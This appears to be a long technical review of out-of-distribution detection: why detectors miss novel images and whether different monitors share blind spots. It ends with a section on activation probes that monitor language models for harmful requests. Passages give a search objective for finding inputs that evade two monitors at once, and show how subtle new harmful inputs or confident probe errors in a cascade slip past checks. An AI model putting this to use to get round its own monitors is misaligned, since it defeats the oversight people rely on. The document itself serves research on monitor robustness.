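The dog example cannot prove that the features contain no difference between cats and dogs, because a plot shows only two dimensions and a Mahalanobis score is only one way to use the rest.

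### An oracle for the features

To test whether the features distinguish familiar images from new ones, Li and colleagues train an *oracle*, a linear classifier, on feature vectors labeled as familiar or new. They then measure its AUROC on other images from the same two sources. A real detector couldn't be trained this way, because it would need examples of the new images in advance. If even the oracle can't separate the two groups, the features probably don't distinguish them.

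They also give Mahalanobis distance some help. A principal component analysis of the familiar and new features together finds the directions along which they vary most. Li and colleagues keep the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gives the best AUROC, and compute the distance in those alone. Write $A_M$ for the AUROC of ordinary Mahalanobis distance, $A_P$ for the helped version and $A_O$ for the oracle. The total error then splits into three parts:

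$$1 - A_M = \underbrace{(1 - A_O)}_{\text{indistinguishable features}} + \underbrace{(A_P - A_M)}_{\text{irrelevant features}} + \underbrace{(A_O - A_P)}_{\text{other}}$$

With made-up values of 0.75, 0.85 and 0.90, the error of 0.25 consists of 0.10 that even the oracle can't remove, 0.10 from irrelevant features and 0.05 from other causes.

Irrelevant features make new images harder to detect because each adds random variation to the distance. Suppose new images differ from familiar ones by three standard deviations along one direction and not at all along the others. A detector that measures distance along only that direction, and accepts 95% of familiar images, misses 15% of the new ones. With nine irrelevant directions added it misses about half, and with 99 it misses about 84%.

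Li and colleagues tested four ImageNet networks, two ResNets and two vision transformers. The oracle made substantial errors on ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from categories outside the thousand classes, so some relevant features were missing. But choosing better directions improved detection with Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points on average, and for the transformers it closed almost all of the gap to the oracle. Much of the error therefore came from the score, even though the paper's best-known example is about missing features.

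The better directions depend on the new images, so engineers can't simply adopt them. With one of the transformers, the 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection of plants and textures considerably worse. Relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM, two scores designed to find the useful directions from familiar data alone, improved detection little or not at all on the transformers.

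Another problem is that logits reflect uncertainty about which familiar label is right, which can be high even for an ordinary photograph. Many ImageNet photographs, for example, show objects from several classes. When Li and colleagues used only such photographs as the familiar data, the AUROC for telling them from ImageNet-OOD was about 0.6.

### The usual remedies

Li and colleagues then examined the common ways of improving a detector. They argue that none of them removes the underlying problem, but the individual results are more varied than this conclusion suggests.

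Hybrid scores combine features with logits. One such score, a plain sum of normalised Mahalanobis distance and normalised softmax confidence, helped some networks on textures but had no clear advantage on plants or ImageNet-OOD. Since logits are computed from the features, adding them can't recover a difference that the features lack.

Outlier exposure also trains the classifier on a collection of outside images, penalizing it unless it spreads its probability evenly over the classes for those images. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, this improved detection on most test sets with new kinds of object, though not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers used. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on familiar kinds of object whose appearance had changed. A network trained to give low confidence on unusual images also gives low confidence on some that it could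 have labelled correctly.

Another approach is to add an "unseen" class. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unseen class. The network learned to use that class for things like cups and skyscrapers, so it recognised bottles and cans as unseen, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

Ensembles and Bayesian methods measure how much plausible models disagree about an input. Li and colleagues object that this disagreement shrinks as familiar data accumulates, while the number of unfamiliar things in the world stays the same. They showed this with a Bayesian last layer on top of fixed features, where more training data made detection worse. The argument is convincing for a last layer but weaker for an ensemble of complete networks, because many networks can agree on all the familiar data and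 still disagree elsewhere. Dietterich and Guyer similarly expect little from ensembles that share one set of features and more from ensembles that explore different ones.

Larger models helped steadily but slowly. The largest that Li and colleagues tested was ViT-G/14, trained with the DINOv2 method on images from across the internet. Even with this network, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was below 0.95. In the model with two equal bell curves, an AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to missing about a quarter of new images at 95% acceptance. The best practical scores did worse than the oracle on all twelve networks compared, and selecting the right directions would have recovered much of the difference. Some apparent gains from scale also have a simpler cause, since networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k did much better on ImageNet-OOD, whose images come from that dataset.

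### Present but weighted down

If the features often differ between new and familiar images, a better score might detect the difference without access to the new images. The *attenuation hypothesis* of Rabinowitz and colleagues suggests looking in the features to which the network gives little weight. To recognise one class, a network must ignore many features that matter for other classes, so it gives them weights close to zero. A new object may activate those features unusually, but the small weights keep this from having much effect on the logit.

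One comparison used 40 familiar photographs from an ImageNet class and 40 new ones that the network had confidently put in the same class. The average logits, 8.96 for the familiar photographs and 8.14 for the new ones, were hard to tell apart, but the unweighted features of the two groups looked clearly different.

Their score, COSTARR, uses the features both before and after weighting. Let $z$ be the feature vector, $w_m$ the weights of the predicted class $m$, and $h = z \odot w_m$ their entry-by-entry product, whose entries add up to the logit. The vector $c$ joins $z$ and $h$ end to end, and $\mu_m$ is the average of $c$ over correctly classified training images of that class. The score, which is high for familiar inputs, is

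$$\lambda \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \cos(c, \mu_m)\big)$$

where $\lambda$ is the largest logit rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. An input must therefore have strong familiar features and also an overall pattern that is normal for its class.

Rabinowitz and colleagues measured accuracy over familiar and new images together, using a threshold they had set on other data. With NINCO as the new images, COSTARR reached 78.8% on the large transformer Hiera-H, compared with 75.8% for PostMax and 74.4% for softmax confidence. On ConvNeXtV2-H, its lead over PostMax was only 0.1 points.

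These gains show that scores can use more of the features than logits do, but they are weaker evidence that attenuation is the reason. If small weights hide the useful information, a version of COSTARR with only the weighted features should do much worse than one with only the unweighted features. On Hiera-H with NINCO, the weighted version scored 0.807 on a combined measure of classification and rejection, the unweighted version 0.809, and the full method 0.812. On ResNet-50, the weighted version did score much lower, at 0.365 against 0.681. But each reduced version also assigns the class itself, so the low score may partly reflect wrong labels. On the stronger networks, most of the benefit may come from comparing an image with the average of its class, with or without the weights.

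The problem of irrelevant features also complicates the attenuation hypothesis. Logits leave out features that might reveal a new object, while Mahalanobis distance includes them along with hundreds of others that only add noise. Restoring ignored features helps only if enough of them carry information about the new input, and nobody can check that in advance.

Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, tried to detect new content more directly. They used a B-cos network, a design whose entire computation for a given input reduces to a single linear map. This map shows which parts of the input the network used. If it points in a very different direction from the input itself, much of the input remains unexplained:

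$$G(x) = 1 - \cos(\text{explanation}, x)$$

They added this to an ordinary score based on the two nearest training examples. On three benchmarks the combination reduced misses by up to 40%, though they used the correct answers to choose the threshold for each class. The benefit varied a lot between pairs of similar classes. Accuracy rose from 78% to 91% with dogs as the familiar class and wolves as the new one, but stayed at 83% with trucks and pickup trucks. On factory defects the method reached an AUROC of 89.3%, well below PatchCore's 99.1%.

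The wolf result suggests that the network hadn't discarded everything that distinguishes wolves from dogs. For this kind of test, Sivaprasad and Fritz compute the unexplained part near the end of the network from an earlier layer's features, which evidently still contained some of the difference. The truck result shows that those features don't always contain such a difference, or that the score doesn't always detect it.

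### Why plain images look probable

All these explanations concern classifiers. A generative model has no classes to separate, yet it often gives new images a higher likelihood than familiar ones. Models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, give higher likelihoods to images from SVHN, a set of house numbers, than to other CIFAR-10 images. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) reports that SVHN's higher likelihood does not depend on the training data, and that likelihood closely follows how well a simple program can compress an image.

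Likelihood here means density, or probability per unit of volume, and an image can have a high density although a model would almost never generate it. Take a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels as a list of 3,072 numbers. Suppose that in familiar images each number independently follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that a duller kind of new image has the same mean but half the spread. A perfect model of the familiar images computes

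$$\log p(x) = -\frac{3072}{2}\log 2\pi - \frac{1}{2}\sum_i x_i^2$$

The sum is about 3,072 for a familiar image and about 768 for a new one, so the new image's log-likelihood is higher by about 1,152. The sum varies by only about 78 across familiar images, so practically every new image gets a higher likelihood than every familiar one, and the AUROC of the likelihood score is close to 0. Yet the model would practically never produce an image that dull, because such images take up an extremely small part of the space.

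*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) makes the same argument for real images: simple images lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the training images, so a model can give them high density and hardly any probability. *Resultant* (2024) describes an analysis in terms of averages. If the new images have distribution $q$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p_\theta(x)] = -\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\theta) - H(q)$$

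The first term lowers the score of new images because they differ from what the model learned, while the second raises it because they have low entropy, meaning they vary little. In the example, the mismatch lowers the dull images' score by about 977, and their lower entropy raises it by about 2,129.

Simplicity can't be the only cause, since *Resultant* notes that complexity doesn't explain cases where new and familiar images are equally complex. Still, *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026) found a preference for simple images in many kinds of deep network, even after training on a single image.

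An obvious fix is to flag likelihoods that are too high as well as those that are too low. This *typicality* test would catch the dull images. Li and colleagues object that whether an image is typical depends on what one measures. In the example, an image with all 3,072 numbers equal to 1 has a sum of squares of exactly 3,072, so the test accepts it as perfectly typical. But its average is 1, while the average of a familiar image is almost always within 0.06 of 0.

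Other repairs use outside information. Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, distorts each input before computing its likelihood, and distorts it more the less it resembles a stored set of familiar images. Familiar images then get higher likelihoods than unfamiliar ones. The method still works when the model receives meaningless noise instead of the image, which suggests that its success comes mostly from the comparison with the stored images.

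A better generative model doesn't solve the problem. Li and colleagues fitted a mixture of normal distributions to ImageNet features, then deliberately made the fit worse by replacing the measured covariance with a simpler one, and detection of ImageNet-OOD improved at every step. They also tested a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, which did reasonably well on plants but failed badly on textures. It could often rebuild noisy texture images accurately, although it had never trained on them. This is also a problem for detectors based on reconstruction error, which rely on the model rebuilding unfamiliar images poorly.

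### How irreducible is the error?

Li and colleagues go too far when they call the oracle's error irreducible and say that no feature-based method can correct it, because another method could sometimes do so even with the same features. Their oracle is linear, so it can only divide the feature space with a flat boundary. If new images lie in the middle with familiar classes all around them, no flat boundary separates the two, but distance from the middle would. Dietterich and Guyer show plots with roughly this arrangement, though a two-dimensional plot can mislead.

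The oracle can also make the features look better than they are. It learns from one collection of new images, so, like the fitted detectors that Lee and Kang tested, it may partly recognise that collection instead of novelty in general.

The evidence in *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) is less open to this objection because several of the tests take the new class from the same collection as the familiar ones. Balachandran removed one class at a time, retrained the network, and recorded how its features changed when parts of the network were switched off. Balachandran then tested how well a linear classifier with access to the answers could pick out the removed class from those records. For scientific papers in a collection of scanned documents, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.96, while the best detector without the answers reached 0.86. For a newsgroup about Mac hardware,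 the figures were 0.88 and at most 0.60, so most of the detectors' error on the newsgroup came from not having the answers. The results come from a single author's preprint, but they agree with Li and colleagues' findings on irrelevant features.

Balachandran's work began with a detector that scored an AUROC of 0.33 on office memos, far worse than chance. Someone had labeled the memos as new, but they were in the training data. After Balachandran removed them and retrained the network, the AUROC was 0.91.

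Some differences are missing from a given network's features, but another network's features can include them. The oracle's error shrinks with larger models, and 80 additional classes raised the AUROC of the largest logit by 13 points. Rozumnyi and colleagues' vision-language models missed only 14% of the 655 ImageNet images when given the right names to compare the images with. Li and colleagues themselves write that detecting new inputs isn't "fundamentally difficult", and that a dog should be easy to tell from a truck.

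The criticism that detectors measure the wrong thing is also limited. Unusual features and low confidence are different from novelty, so checking for them can't guarantee that a detector will catch a novel input. But the criticism doesn't establish how often detectors fail, and on photographs of plants the best ones miss only about one in a hundred.

Part of the difficulty comes from the task itself. A detector that lets 95% of familiar inputs through has to accept some region of the input space, and it will miss any new kind of input that falls inside that region. Familiar data alone can't show which new kinds will turn up there, or which of them matter. Li and colleagues describe training data with a thousand breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, an accurate model of the breeds makes a typical dog look a hundred times less probable than a typical cat.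 This difference is useless for detecting other animals, because a detector built for that purpose should treat all dogs alike. Someone still has to decide that breed doesn't matter, however accurate the model of the training data is.

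## Do different monitors miss the same inputs?

Every detector has to accept some region of the input space, but two detectors may accept different regions, so one can catch inputs that the other misses. A second monitor therefore helps a lot if its blind spots differ from those of the first, but adds almost nothing if they are the same.

### Joint misses in numbers

Suppose two detectors each miss 30% of new inputs. If their misses are independent, $0.3 \times 0.3 = 9\%$ of new inputs get past both. If they miss exactly the same inputs, the second detector changes nothing and 30% get through. Between these cases, the answer depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the misses, counting a miss as 1 and a catch as 0. For two detectors with the same miss rate $m$,

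$$\Pr(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m)$$

With $m = 0.3$ and $\rho = 0.5$, this gives 19.5%, so adding the second detector reduces misses by only half as much as adding an independent one would. The second detector misses 65% of the inputs that the first one misses, instead of 30%.

Two detectors' misses can be correlated simply because some kinds of input are hard for both. Suppose a quarter of new inputs are near-familiar, and each detector misses 90% of these and 10% of the rest, for an overall miss rate of 30%. Even if the misses are independent within each group, both detectors miss $0.25 \times 0.9^2 + 0.75 \times 0.1^2 = 21\%$ of new inputs, including 81% of the near-familiar ones.

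Suppose each detector has a different hard quarter. The share of inputs that both miss drops to $2 \times 0.25 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.1^2 = 5\%$, which is better than the 9% for independent misses.

Benchmarks usually report a separate miss rate for each detector, and two such rates only put limits on the overlap:

$$\max(0,\; m_1 + m_2 - 1) \;\le\; \Pr(\text{both miss}) \;\le\; \min(m_1, m_2)$$

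Two monitors' miss rates sometimes put tight limits on the share of inputs that both miss. On the older ResNet-50 that Lee and Kang tested, softmax confidence missed 85% of SSB-hard images and Mahalanobis++ missed 90%, so at least 75% of the images got past both. On Textures, the same two scores missed 66% and 6%, so at most 6% got past both.

For the strongest networks on the hardest images, the limits on how many misses they share are too wide to be useful. EVA02-L missed 65.0% of the 655 new images that Rozumnyi and colleagues found inside ImageNet, and DINOv3-7B missed 64.4%. The number of images both networks missed could be anywhere from 193 to 422, and would be about 274 if their misses were independent. Counting those images would answer the question directly.

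### Classes that are hard for every network

In *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) looked for the classes that each of 525 ImageNet classifiers was worst at recognising as new. They took the new classes from ImageNet-21k and removed any that overlapped with the thousand familiar ones. For example, they removed "bear" because "brown bear" is familiar, and "pool table" because pictures of pool tables usually show pool balls. Each remaining class had 200 photographs, 150 for measuring its difficulty and 50 for testing.

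They then built a separate test for each network:

1. They averaged the network's softmax confidence over the 150 photographs of each new class. High confidence means that the class is hard to detect.
2. They sorted all new classes from easiest to hardest.
3. They picked eleven groups of a thousand classes at equal steps along this list. Severity level 0 holds the easiest thousand, level 5 the middle and level 10 the hardest.
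4. They measured the AUROC at each level with the 50 photographs per class that they had set aside.

Detection got worse with each level, and at level 10 it was close to chance for all the networks. An earlier version of the study, *Which Models Are Innately Best at Uncertainty Estimation?* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2022), counted 12,563 new classes after filtering, so level 10 held the hardest 8%. Each network therefore had about a thousand kinds of object that its confidence scores barely separated from familiar ones. The ranking and the test used different photographs of the same classes, so these are blind spots rather than bad luck with single pictures.

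Each network has its own list of hardest classes, so the near-chance result doesn't show that the networks share these blind spots. But the lists overlap. Galil and colleagues found that some classes reached level 10 for most or even all of the networks. Their example is the viceroy, a butterfly that looks almost exactly like the monarch except for a black line across its hindwing. The monarch is one of the thousand familiar classes, and all 525 networks labelled more than half of the viceroy photographs as monarchs.

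A wrong label alone would not be a miss, but the viceroy's place at level 10 shows that the confidence was high as well.

Apart from such classes, Galil and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of a new class is "usually subjective" and changes greatly from network to network. Their evidence is that most classes appear at each level for at least one network. The 2022 analysis of 484 networks had a similar result. Some classes were at level 10 for every network, but no class was at the same lower level for all of them.

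This is weaker evidence of different blind spots than it may seem. With hundreds of networks, one unusual network is enough to put a class at an unusual level or to stop a class from being common to all. The middle levels are also narrow, so a class of medium difficulty for every network would still move between levels 4, 5 and 6. Level 0 is a fairer comparison with level 10 because it is also at an end of the scale, and no class was among the easiest thousand for all 484 networks.

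The classes common to all the lists at level 10 are much stronger evidence in the other direction. If each network's list were a random 8% of the classes, the chance of even one class appearing on all 484 lists would be practically zero. Neither result shows how much two typical lists overlap. Two lists of a thousand classes would share about 80 if they were random, and nearly all of them if the two networks had the same blind spots.

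Errors in the test images could also make networks look more alike than they are. Galil and colleagues removed overlapping categories by name, but photographs from the remaining categories can still contain familiar objects, as many in SSB-hard do. If several good detectors accept such a photograph, the benchmark counts it as a shared miss. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) reports an extreme case from an older group of test sets, in which a "new" image was a re-encoded copy of an ImageNet validation photograph.

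### A second network against the first one's hardest classes

Galil and colleagues give an argument about how one network performs on the classes that are hardest for another. Let $Z$ be the hardest thousand classes for network A and $K$ the hardest thousand for network B, and suppose that A does better on $Z$ than B does on $K$. Since $Z$ is A's worst group, A does at least as well on $K$:

$$\text{AUROC}(A, K) \;\ge\; \text{AUROC}(A, Z) \;>\; \text{AUROC}(B, K)$$

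So the network with the better worst case also does better on the other network's hardest classes. But the guaranteed gain is small, because all the networks were near chance at level 10. The argument is also approximate, since the lists rank classes by average confidence, not AUROC.

ImageNet-O, a set of images chosen because they fooled a ResNet-50, can be used to test whether other networks miss the same inputs. Every other network that Galil and colleagues tested did better on it than the ResNet-50. The way the images were chosen explains some of this, but many networks did quite well. According to the 2022 analysis, the images were harder for networks similar to the ResNet-50 than for others.

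Networks that learn in another way may have different blind spots. CLIP is a vision-language model that compares a picture with the names of the classes. Averaged over all levels, its best version detected new classes better than 96% of the other networks, but at level 10 it fell below the median. Galil and colleagues hypothesize that similar names mislead CLIP. For example, it might mistake another butterfly for a "monarch butterfly" because both are called butterflies, even if they look quite different. An ordinary classifier is more likely to confuse butterflies that look alike. If this is right, a monitor based on CLIP and one based on an ordinary classifier would both miss viceroy butterflies, which look like monarchs, but only the CLIP monitor would miss the less similar butterflies.

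### Different scores on the same features

When a network produces the same features for a new input as for a familiar one, all detectors that rely on those features miss the new input. If the features differ, one detector may detect the difference while another misses it.

Kaur, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Are All Outliers Alike?*, demonstrated this on an artificial dataset. The familiar points form two interlocking crescents in a plane, one for each class, and the new points form three clusters. Cluster A lies far from all the training data. Cluster B lies within the overall spread of the training data but away from both classes. Cluster C lies near the boundary between the classes. Four scores, all reading the same small classifier, failed on different clusters:

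| Score | Clusters it fails to detect | Miss rate at 95% acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance to the training data as a whole | B and C | 61% |
| Softmax confidence | A | 39% |
| Reconstruction error, computed for each class | C | 19% |
| Disagreement among the labels of the nearest neighbours | A and B | 85% |

Softmax confidence fails far from the training data because a classifier can assign its label a very high probability there. Neighbour disagreement fails there too, because the training points nearest a distant input may all belong to one class. Mahalanobis distance to the data as a whole fails on B because a single ellipse around both crescents includes the gap between them.

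The scores overlapped little in the points they caught. Neighbour disagreement caught 15% of the new points and Mahalanobis distance caught 39.09%. Together they caught 54.09%, exactly the sum, as one would expect if no point was caught by both. If their detections had been statistically independent, they would have caught 48% together. With all four scores, Kaur and colleagues caught 99.55%.

The clusters were made to illustrate kinds of novelty that suit different scores, so they can't show how often real inputs divide so neatly. The paper also shows four photographs, from classes such as sea, road, bee and butterfly, that Mahalanobis distance missed and the combination caught. These examples show that the misses can differ, but they don't show how often this happens.

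*Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, a newer and broader study, compares detectors built on vision-language models across seventeen domains. Mahalanobis distance had the lowest average error, but its error rate reached 96% on ImageNet. NegLabel, which uses a second list of names, had the best worst-case result but did badly on CIFAR-100 and handwritten digits. Different scores worked best even on closely related datasets. The paper concludes that extra resources, such as a set of familiar images or an outside list of words, can shift a failure to other data instead of removing it.

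Other evidence suggests that the same kinds of novelty are hard to detect with different scores. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann et al., 2026) compared energy, Mahalanobis distance and SHE, another feature-based score, on networks trained on CIFAR-10. All three scores placed flipped CIFAR-10 photographs and photographs with small adversarial changes closest to the familiar images, and rated butterflies and handwritten digits as more novel.

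In the earlier calculation, this kind of agreement raised the joint miss rate from 9% to 21%. But we would also expect this order from any sensible detector, because a flipped photograph of a dog still shows a dog. We can't tell from agreement about broad kinds of novelty whether two detectors miss the same individual butterfly images.

Jaziri and colleagues also prove that any single score has a blind spot. A new distribution can draw some familiar inputs more often and others with the same score less often. Doing this for many values of the score changes the mix of inputs but not the distribution of scores, so a detector flags inputs from the new distribution exactly as often as familiar ones.

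If many inputs share the same pair of scores, the same construction works for two detectors, so adding a second detector can't remove every blind spot. The construction only changes the proportions of familiar inputs and doesn't produce a new kind of object, but a strange input can also pass two detectors. The image made entirely of 1s has a normal sum of squares but an abnormal average, so checking the average would catch it. An image that alternates between 1 and −1 passes both checks.

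*MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for networks that predict material properties, separates misses that another score could catch from misses common to all scores. It compares 15 detectors with a probe, a classifier like Li and colleagues' oracle. On some tasks, the probe reached AUROCs of 0.7 to 1.0, while the detector with the best average stayed near 0.5 or 0.6. The features distinguish new materials on these tasks, so a different score might detect them. On other tasks, both the probe and the detectors stayed near 0.5, and a more flexible probe did no better.

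On the tasks where even the probe failed, all 15 detectors share a blind spot. Changing the network's architecture didn't move any dataset into or out of this group, and the differences between random seeds were far too small to do so.

### The same training with another random seed

For ordinary photographs, the random seed, which sets a network's initial weights and the order of its training images, can matter a great deal. In *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023) trained five copies of DenseNet121, an image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the seed. The five copies had almost identical accuracies, from 74.25% to 74.46%.

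RankFeat is a detector that removes the dominant component of a network's features before computing a score. Its miss rates on the same test set ranged from 46.6% to 84.7% across five seeds. The detector with the highest miss rate must therefore have missed images that the one with the lowest rate caught, amounting to at least 38% of the test set. So two networks with the same design and training data can differ widely in what they miss. The seed also affected which method looked better. In one comparison of three networks, RankFeat beat the energy score on one and lost to it on the other two.

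The softmax score varied far less, with miss rates on iNaturalist from 55.7% to 61.0% across the five copies of DenseNet121. Fang and colleagues measured how many images each network missed, but not how many the networks missed in common. Given these rates, the best and worst networks could both have missed anywhere from 17% to 56% of the images, so their misses could overlap almost completely or very little. The large differences for RankFeat prove that misses can differ, and networks with similar softmax miss rates may also miss different images.

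*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) extends the comparison to different training methods, testing 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50. Detection improved with network accuracy at first, then declined among the most accurate versions. Results varied less across detectors and networks for near-familiar images than for extreme or synthetic ones. This would be expected if near-familiar images were hard for all detectors, but the figures again measure overall performance, not which images each detector missed.

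### One detector's worst misses, shown to the others

The most direct way to test whether detectors share blind spots is to give one detector the inputs that fool another. Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022) did this in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, with networks trained on CIFAR-10. The new images were house numbers from SVHN and faces from CelebA. They report results for 14 detectors, 11 of which had AUROCs above 0.9 on ordinary house numbers.

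Earlier researchers had mostly tested robustness by adding faint noise to new images, which rarely occurs naturally. Yoon and colleagues varied the images in more natural ways and searched for the variants that each detector found most familiar:

1. A generator $g$ turns a short list of numbers $z$ into an image. One generator rotates, shifts, scales and shears a given photograph. Another changes its brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. A third, the image generator StyleGAN2, trained on the new images and can produce unlimited further house numbers or faces from 64 numbers.
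2. The search changes $z$ slightly at random and computes the detector's score for the resulting image. If the novelty score falls, the search keeps the change.
3. If the score rises by $\delta$, the search keeps the change with probability $e^{-\delta}$, where $\delta$ is in units of the standard deviation of familiar scores. These occasional steps in the wrong direction help it escape from dead ends.
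4. After 2,000 steps, the search keeps the image with the lowest score. Yoon and colleagues ran 5,000 searches for each test.

Near-perfect detectors turned out to be far from equal. The table shows AUROCs for five of them:

| Detector | House numbers | Rotated or shifted | Recoloured | Generated | Faces | Generated faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.993 | 0.747 | 0.484 | 0.169 | 0.796 | 0.046 |
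| SNGP | 0.994 | 0.761 | 0.892 | 0.488 | 0.882 | 0.145 |
| ATOM | 0.996 | 0.908 | 0.974 | 0.616 | 0.998 | 0.771 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.997 | 0.751 | 0.953 | 0.620 | 0.992 | 0.736 |
| CSI | 0.998 | 0.940 | 0.992 | 0.893 | 0.890 | 0.484 |

SNGP is a classifier designed to preserve distances between inputs, ATOM is a classifier trained on chosen outside images, and CSI combines several scores in a feature space learned without labels. CSI held up well under rotation and recolouring, probably because its training included similar changes, but its AUROC for generated faces was slightly worse than chance.

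These figures come from the worst images that a long search could find, so they are weak evidence of how often a detector would fail in use. Even if only one variant in a thousand gets past a detector, a search that tries 2,000 independent variants has about an 86% chance of finding at least one.

The detectors wrongly accepted different kinds of images. Mahalanobis distance accepted pink and cyan images. ACET, a classifier trained to resist small perturbations, accepted generated faces with a certain expression. SSD, which, like CSI, learns its features without labels, repeatedly accepted images of blond white women.

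Yoon and colleagues then tested each detector on the others' worst cases. Mahalanobis distance and a normalised autoencoder missed other detectors' worst cases as well as their own. Among the remaining detectors, misses transferred more easily between similar designs, such as SSD and CSI, or outlier exposure and three other classifiers (GOOD, ACET and CEDA). Strong detectors of different design shared far fewer misses. For example, outlier exposure and CSI detected each other's worst cases.

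The four classifiers share a design, but they also all learned from outside images in the same large collection, 80 Million Tiny Images. The transfer between them could therefore reflect gaps in that collection instead of their design. The transfer between SSD and CSI is better evidence for design, because neither used outside images.

Outlier exposure and CSI both learned from CIFAR-10, yet their worst misses differed, so training on the same familiar images is not enough to make two detectors share their worst misses. But two detectors can have different blind spots and still not complement each other. In Tan and Maxion's experiment, the probability-based detector caught every inserted sequence, so adding stide would not have helped.

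It would also be wrong to conclude that no image fools both outlier exposure and CSI. Yoon and colleagues searched against one detector at a time, so nothing drew the search towards images that both accept. To look for those, one would minimise the larger of the two scores:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \; \max\big(s_1(g(z)),\; s_2(g(z))\big)$$

Someone trying to evade both monitors would search this way. If even the best result of a thorough search stays above both thresholds, that is much stronger evidence that the pair is hard to evade than if the pair only detects images made to evade one monitor.

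All of these transfer results date from 2022 and use images of 32 by 32 pixels. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with networks and detectors from 2025 and 2026. The closest recent work is *HALO* (2025), which exchanges deliberately perturbed images, rather than natural variations, between only two robust detectors, HALO and ATD, again on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. This test mainly checks whether a detector's robustness is real. A network can make the usual attack fail by hiding the gradients that the attack follows, but an image made for another network can still succeed. The search by Yoon and colleagues avoids this problem because it uses only scores, not gradients.

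### Hard inputs, common data or common design

Different monitors miss the same viceroys partly because viceroys look so much like monarchs that birds and people confuse them too. If a photograph is too blurred to show the black line on the viceroy's wing, no monitor that uses only the photograph can tell the two species apart.

But even for the viceroy, resemblance to the monarch may not be the only cause of the miss. ImageNet's training photographs may include viceroys labelled "monarch", just as its validation set has tayras labelled "weasel". People mislabel training images when a resemblance misleads them, so the two causes tend to occur together.

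In the 2022 analysis, 105 of the 484 networks classified a photograph of a viceroy butterfly as a fox squirrel. This error is harder to explain by resemblance, because people don't mistake butterflies for squirrels. More than a fifth of the networks would not pick the same wrong label out of a thousand by chance. Something in the picture, perhaps its colours or background, must resemble what these networks learned from ImageNet's squirrel photographs, so the shared error would come from their common training data. However, this is only one picture, and Galil and colleagues did not test why so many networks gave it the same label.

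*OODBench* (2026) found signs of a common weakness in vision-language models. It measured how much the performance of nine models dropped on images outside their usual distribution and on images that were merely hard. The variance of this drop across models was 4.59 times as large on the hard images as on the out-of-distribution ones ($p = 0.023$). *OODBench* interprets this as a difficulty with unfamiliar images that depends little on the model. With only nine models, the comparison is imprecise. It also measures task performance rather than whether a detector raises an alarm, and two models can lose the same amount of performance on entirely different images.

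None of these studies cleanly separates the three causes. That would require training networks of several designs on several datasets, then counting the misses they share on the same new images. If the networks still shared misses when both the design and the data changed, the images themselves would be the likely cause. If the overlap disappeared when only the design or only the training data changed, that factor would be responsible. The comparison between outlier exposure and CSI changes the design but also adds outside data. CLIP differs from ordinary classifiers in both design and training data, so a difference between their blind spots can't be attributed to either factor alone.

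## Do monitors that read a language model's activations have the same blind spots?

Most of the evidence so far comes from images. In a language model, a monitor can read the activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for every piece of text. To build one, engineers either train a *probe* on labelled examples of one concept, such as a high-stakes request, or fit a novelty detector to normal activations alone. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), earlier work found that probes can reliably detect high-stakes conversations and deceptive intent, often sooner and with less computation than classifiers that read the text.

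The two designs have different blind spots in principle. How much their misses overlap in practice is mostly unknown.

### What each design must miss

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, describe the simplest kind of probe. It averages the activations over a prompt to get one vector $z$ and computes

$$s(x) = w_0 + w^\top z$$

A sigmoid function then turns $s$ into a probability that the prompt is harmful. Training on labelled harmful and harmless prompts sets the weights $w$. A high score means the concept seems to be present, not that the input is unfamiliar, so a miss is a harmful prompt that the probe accepts.

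The probe's score changes only when the activations move along $w$. If a new form of harm shifts them at right angles to $w$, the probe misses it, however large the shift. A novelty detector needs no examples of harm and could catch that shift. But it misses new behaviour that produces ordinary activations, and it flags harmless text that is unusual.

Suppose the activations have 100 independent directions, each with a standard deviation of 1 on normal text. The probe reads direction 1, the novelty detector uses Mahalanobis distance over all 100, and both accept 95% of normal inputs:

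| Harmful input | Missed by the probe | Missed by the novelty detector |
|---|---|---|
| Known form, shifted by 3 along direction 1 | 9% | 84% |
| New form, shifted by 10 along another direction | 95% | almost none |
| New form, shifted by 3 along another direction | 95% | 84% |

In the last case, about 80% of the inputs get past both monitors, so the two designs share a blind spot for subtle new forms of harm.

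A probe's confident misses matter more when the probe is the first stage of a cascade. In the cascade that Oldfield and colleagues built, the terms that take more compute run only if the estimated probability that a prompt is harmful is close enough to one half, so a harmful prompt that the probe confidently classifies as harmless never reaches the stronger check.

### Harmful requests in new words

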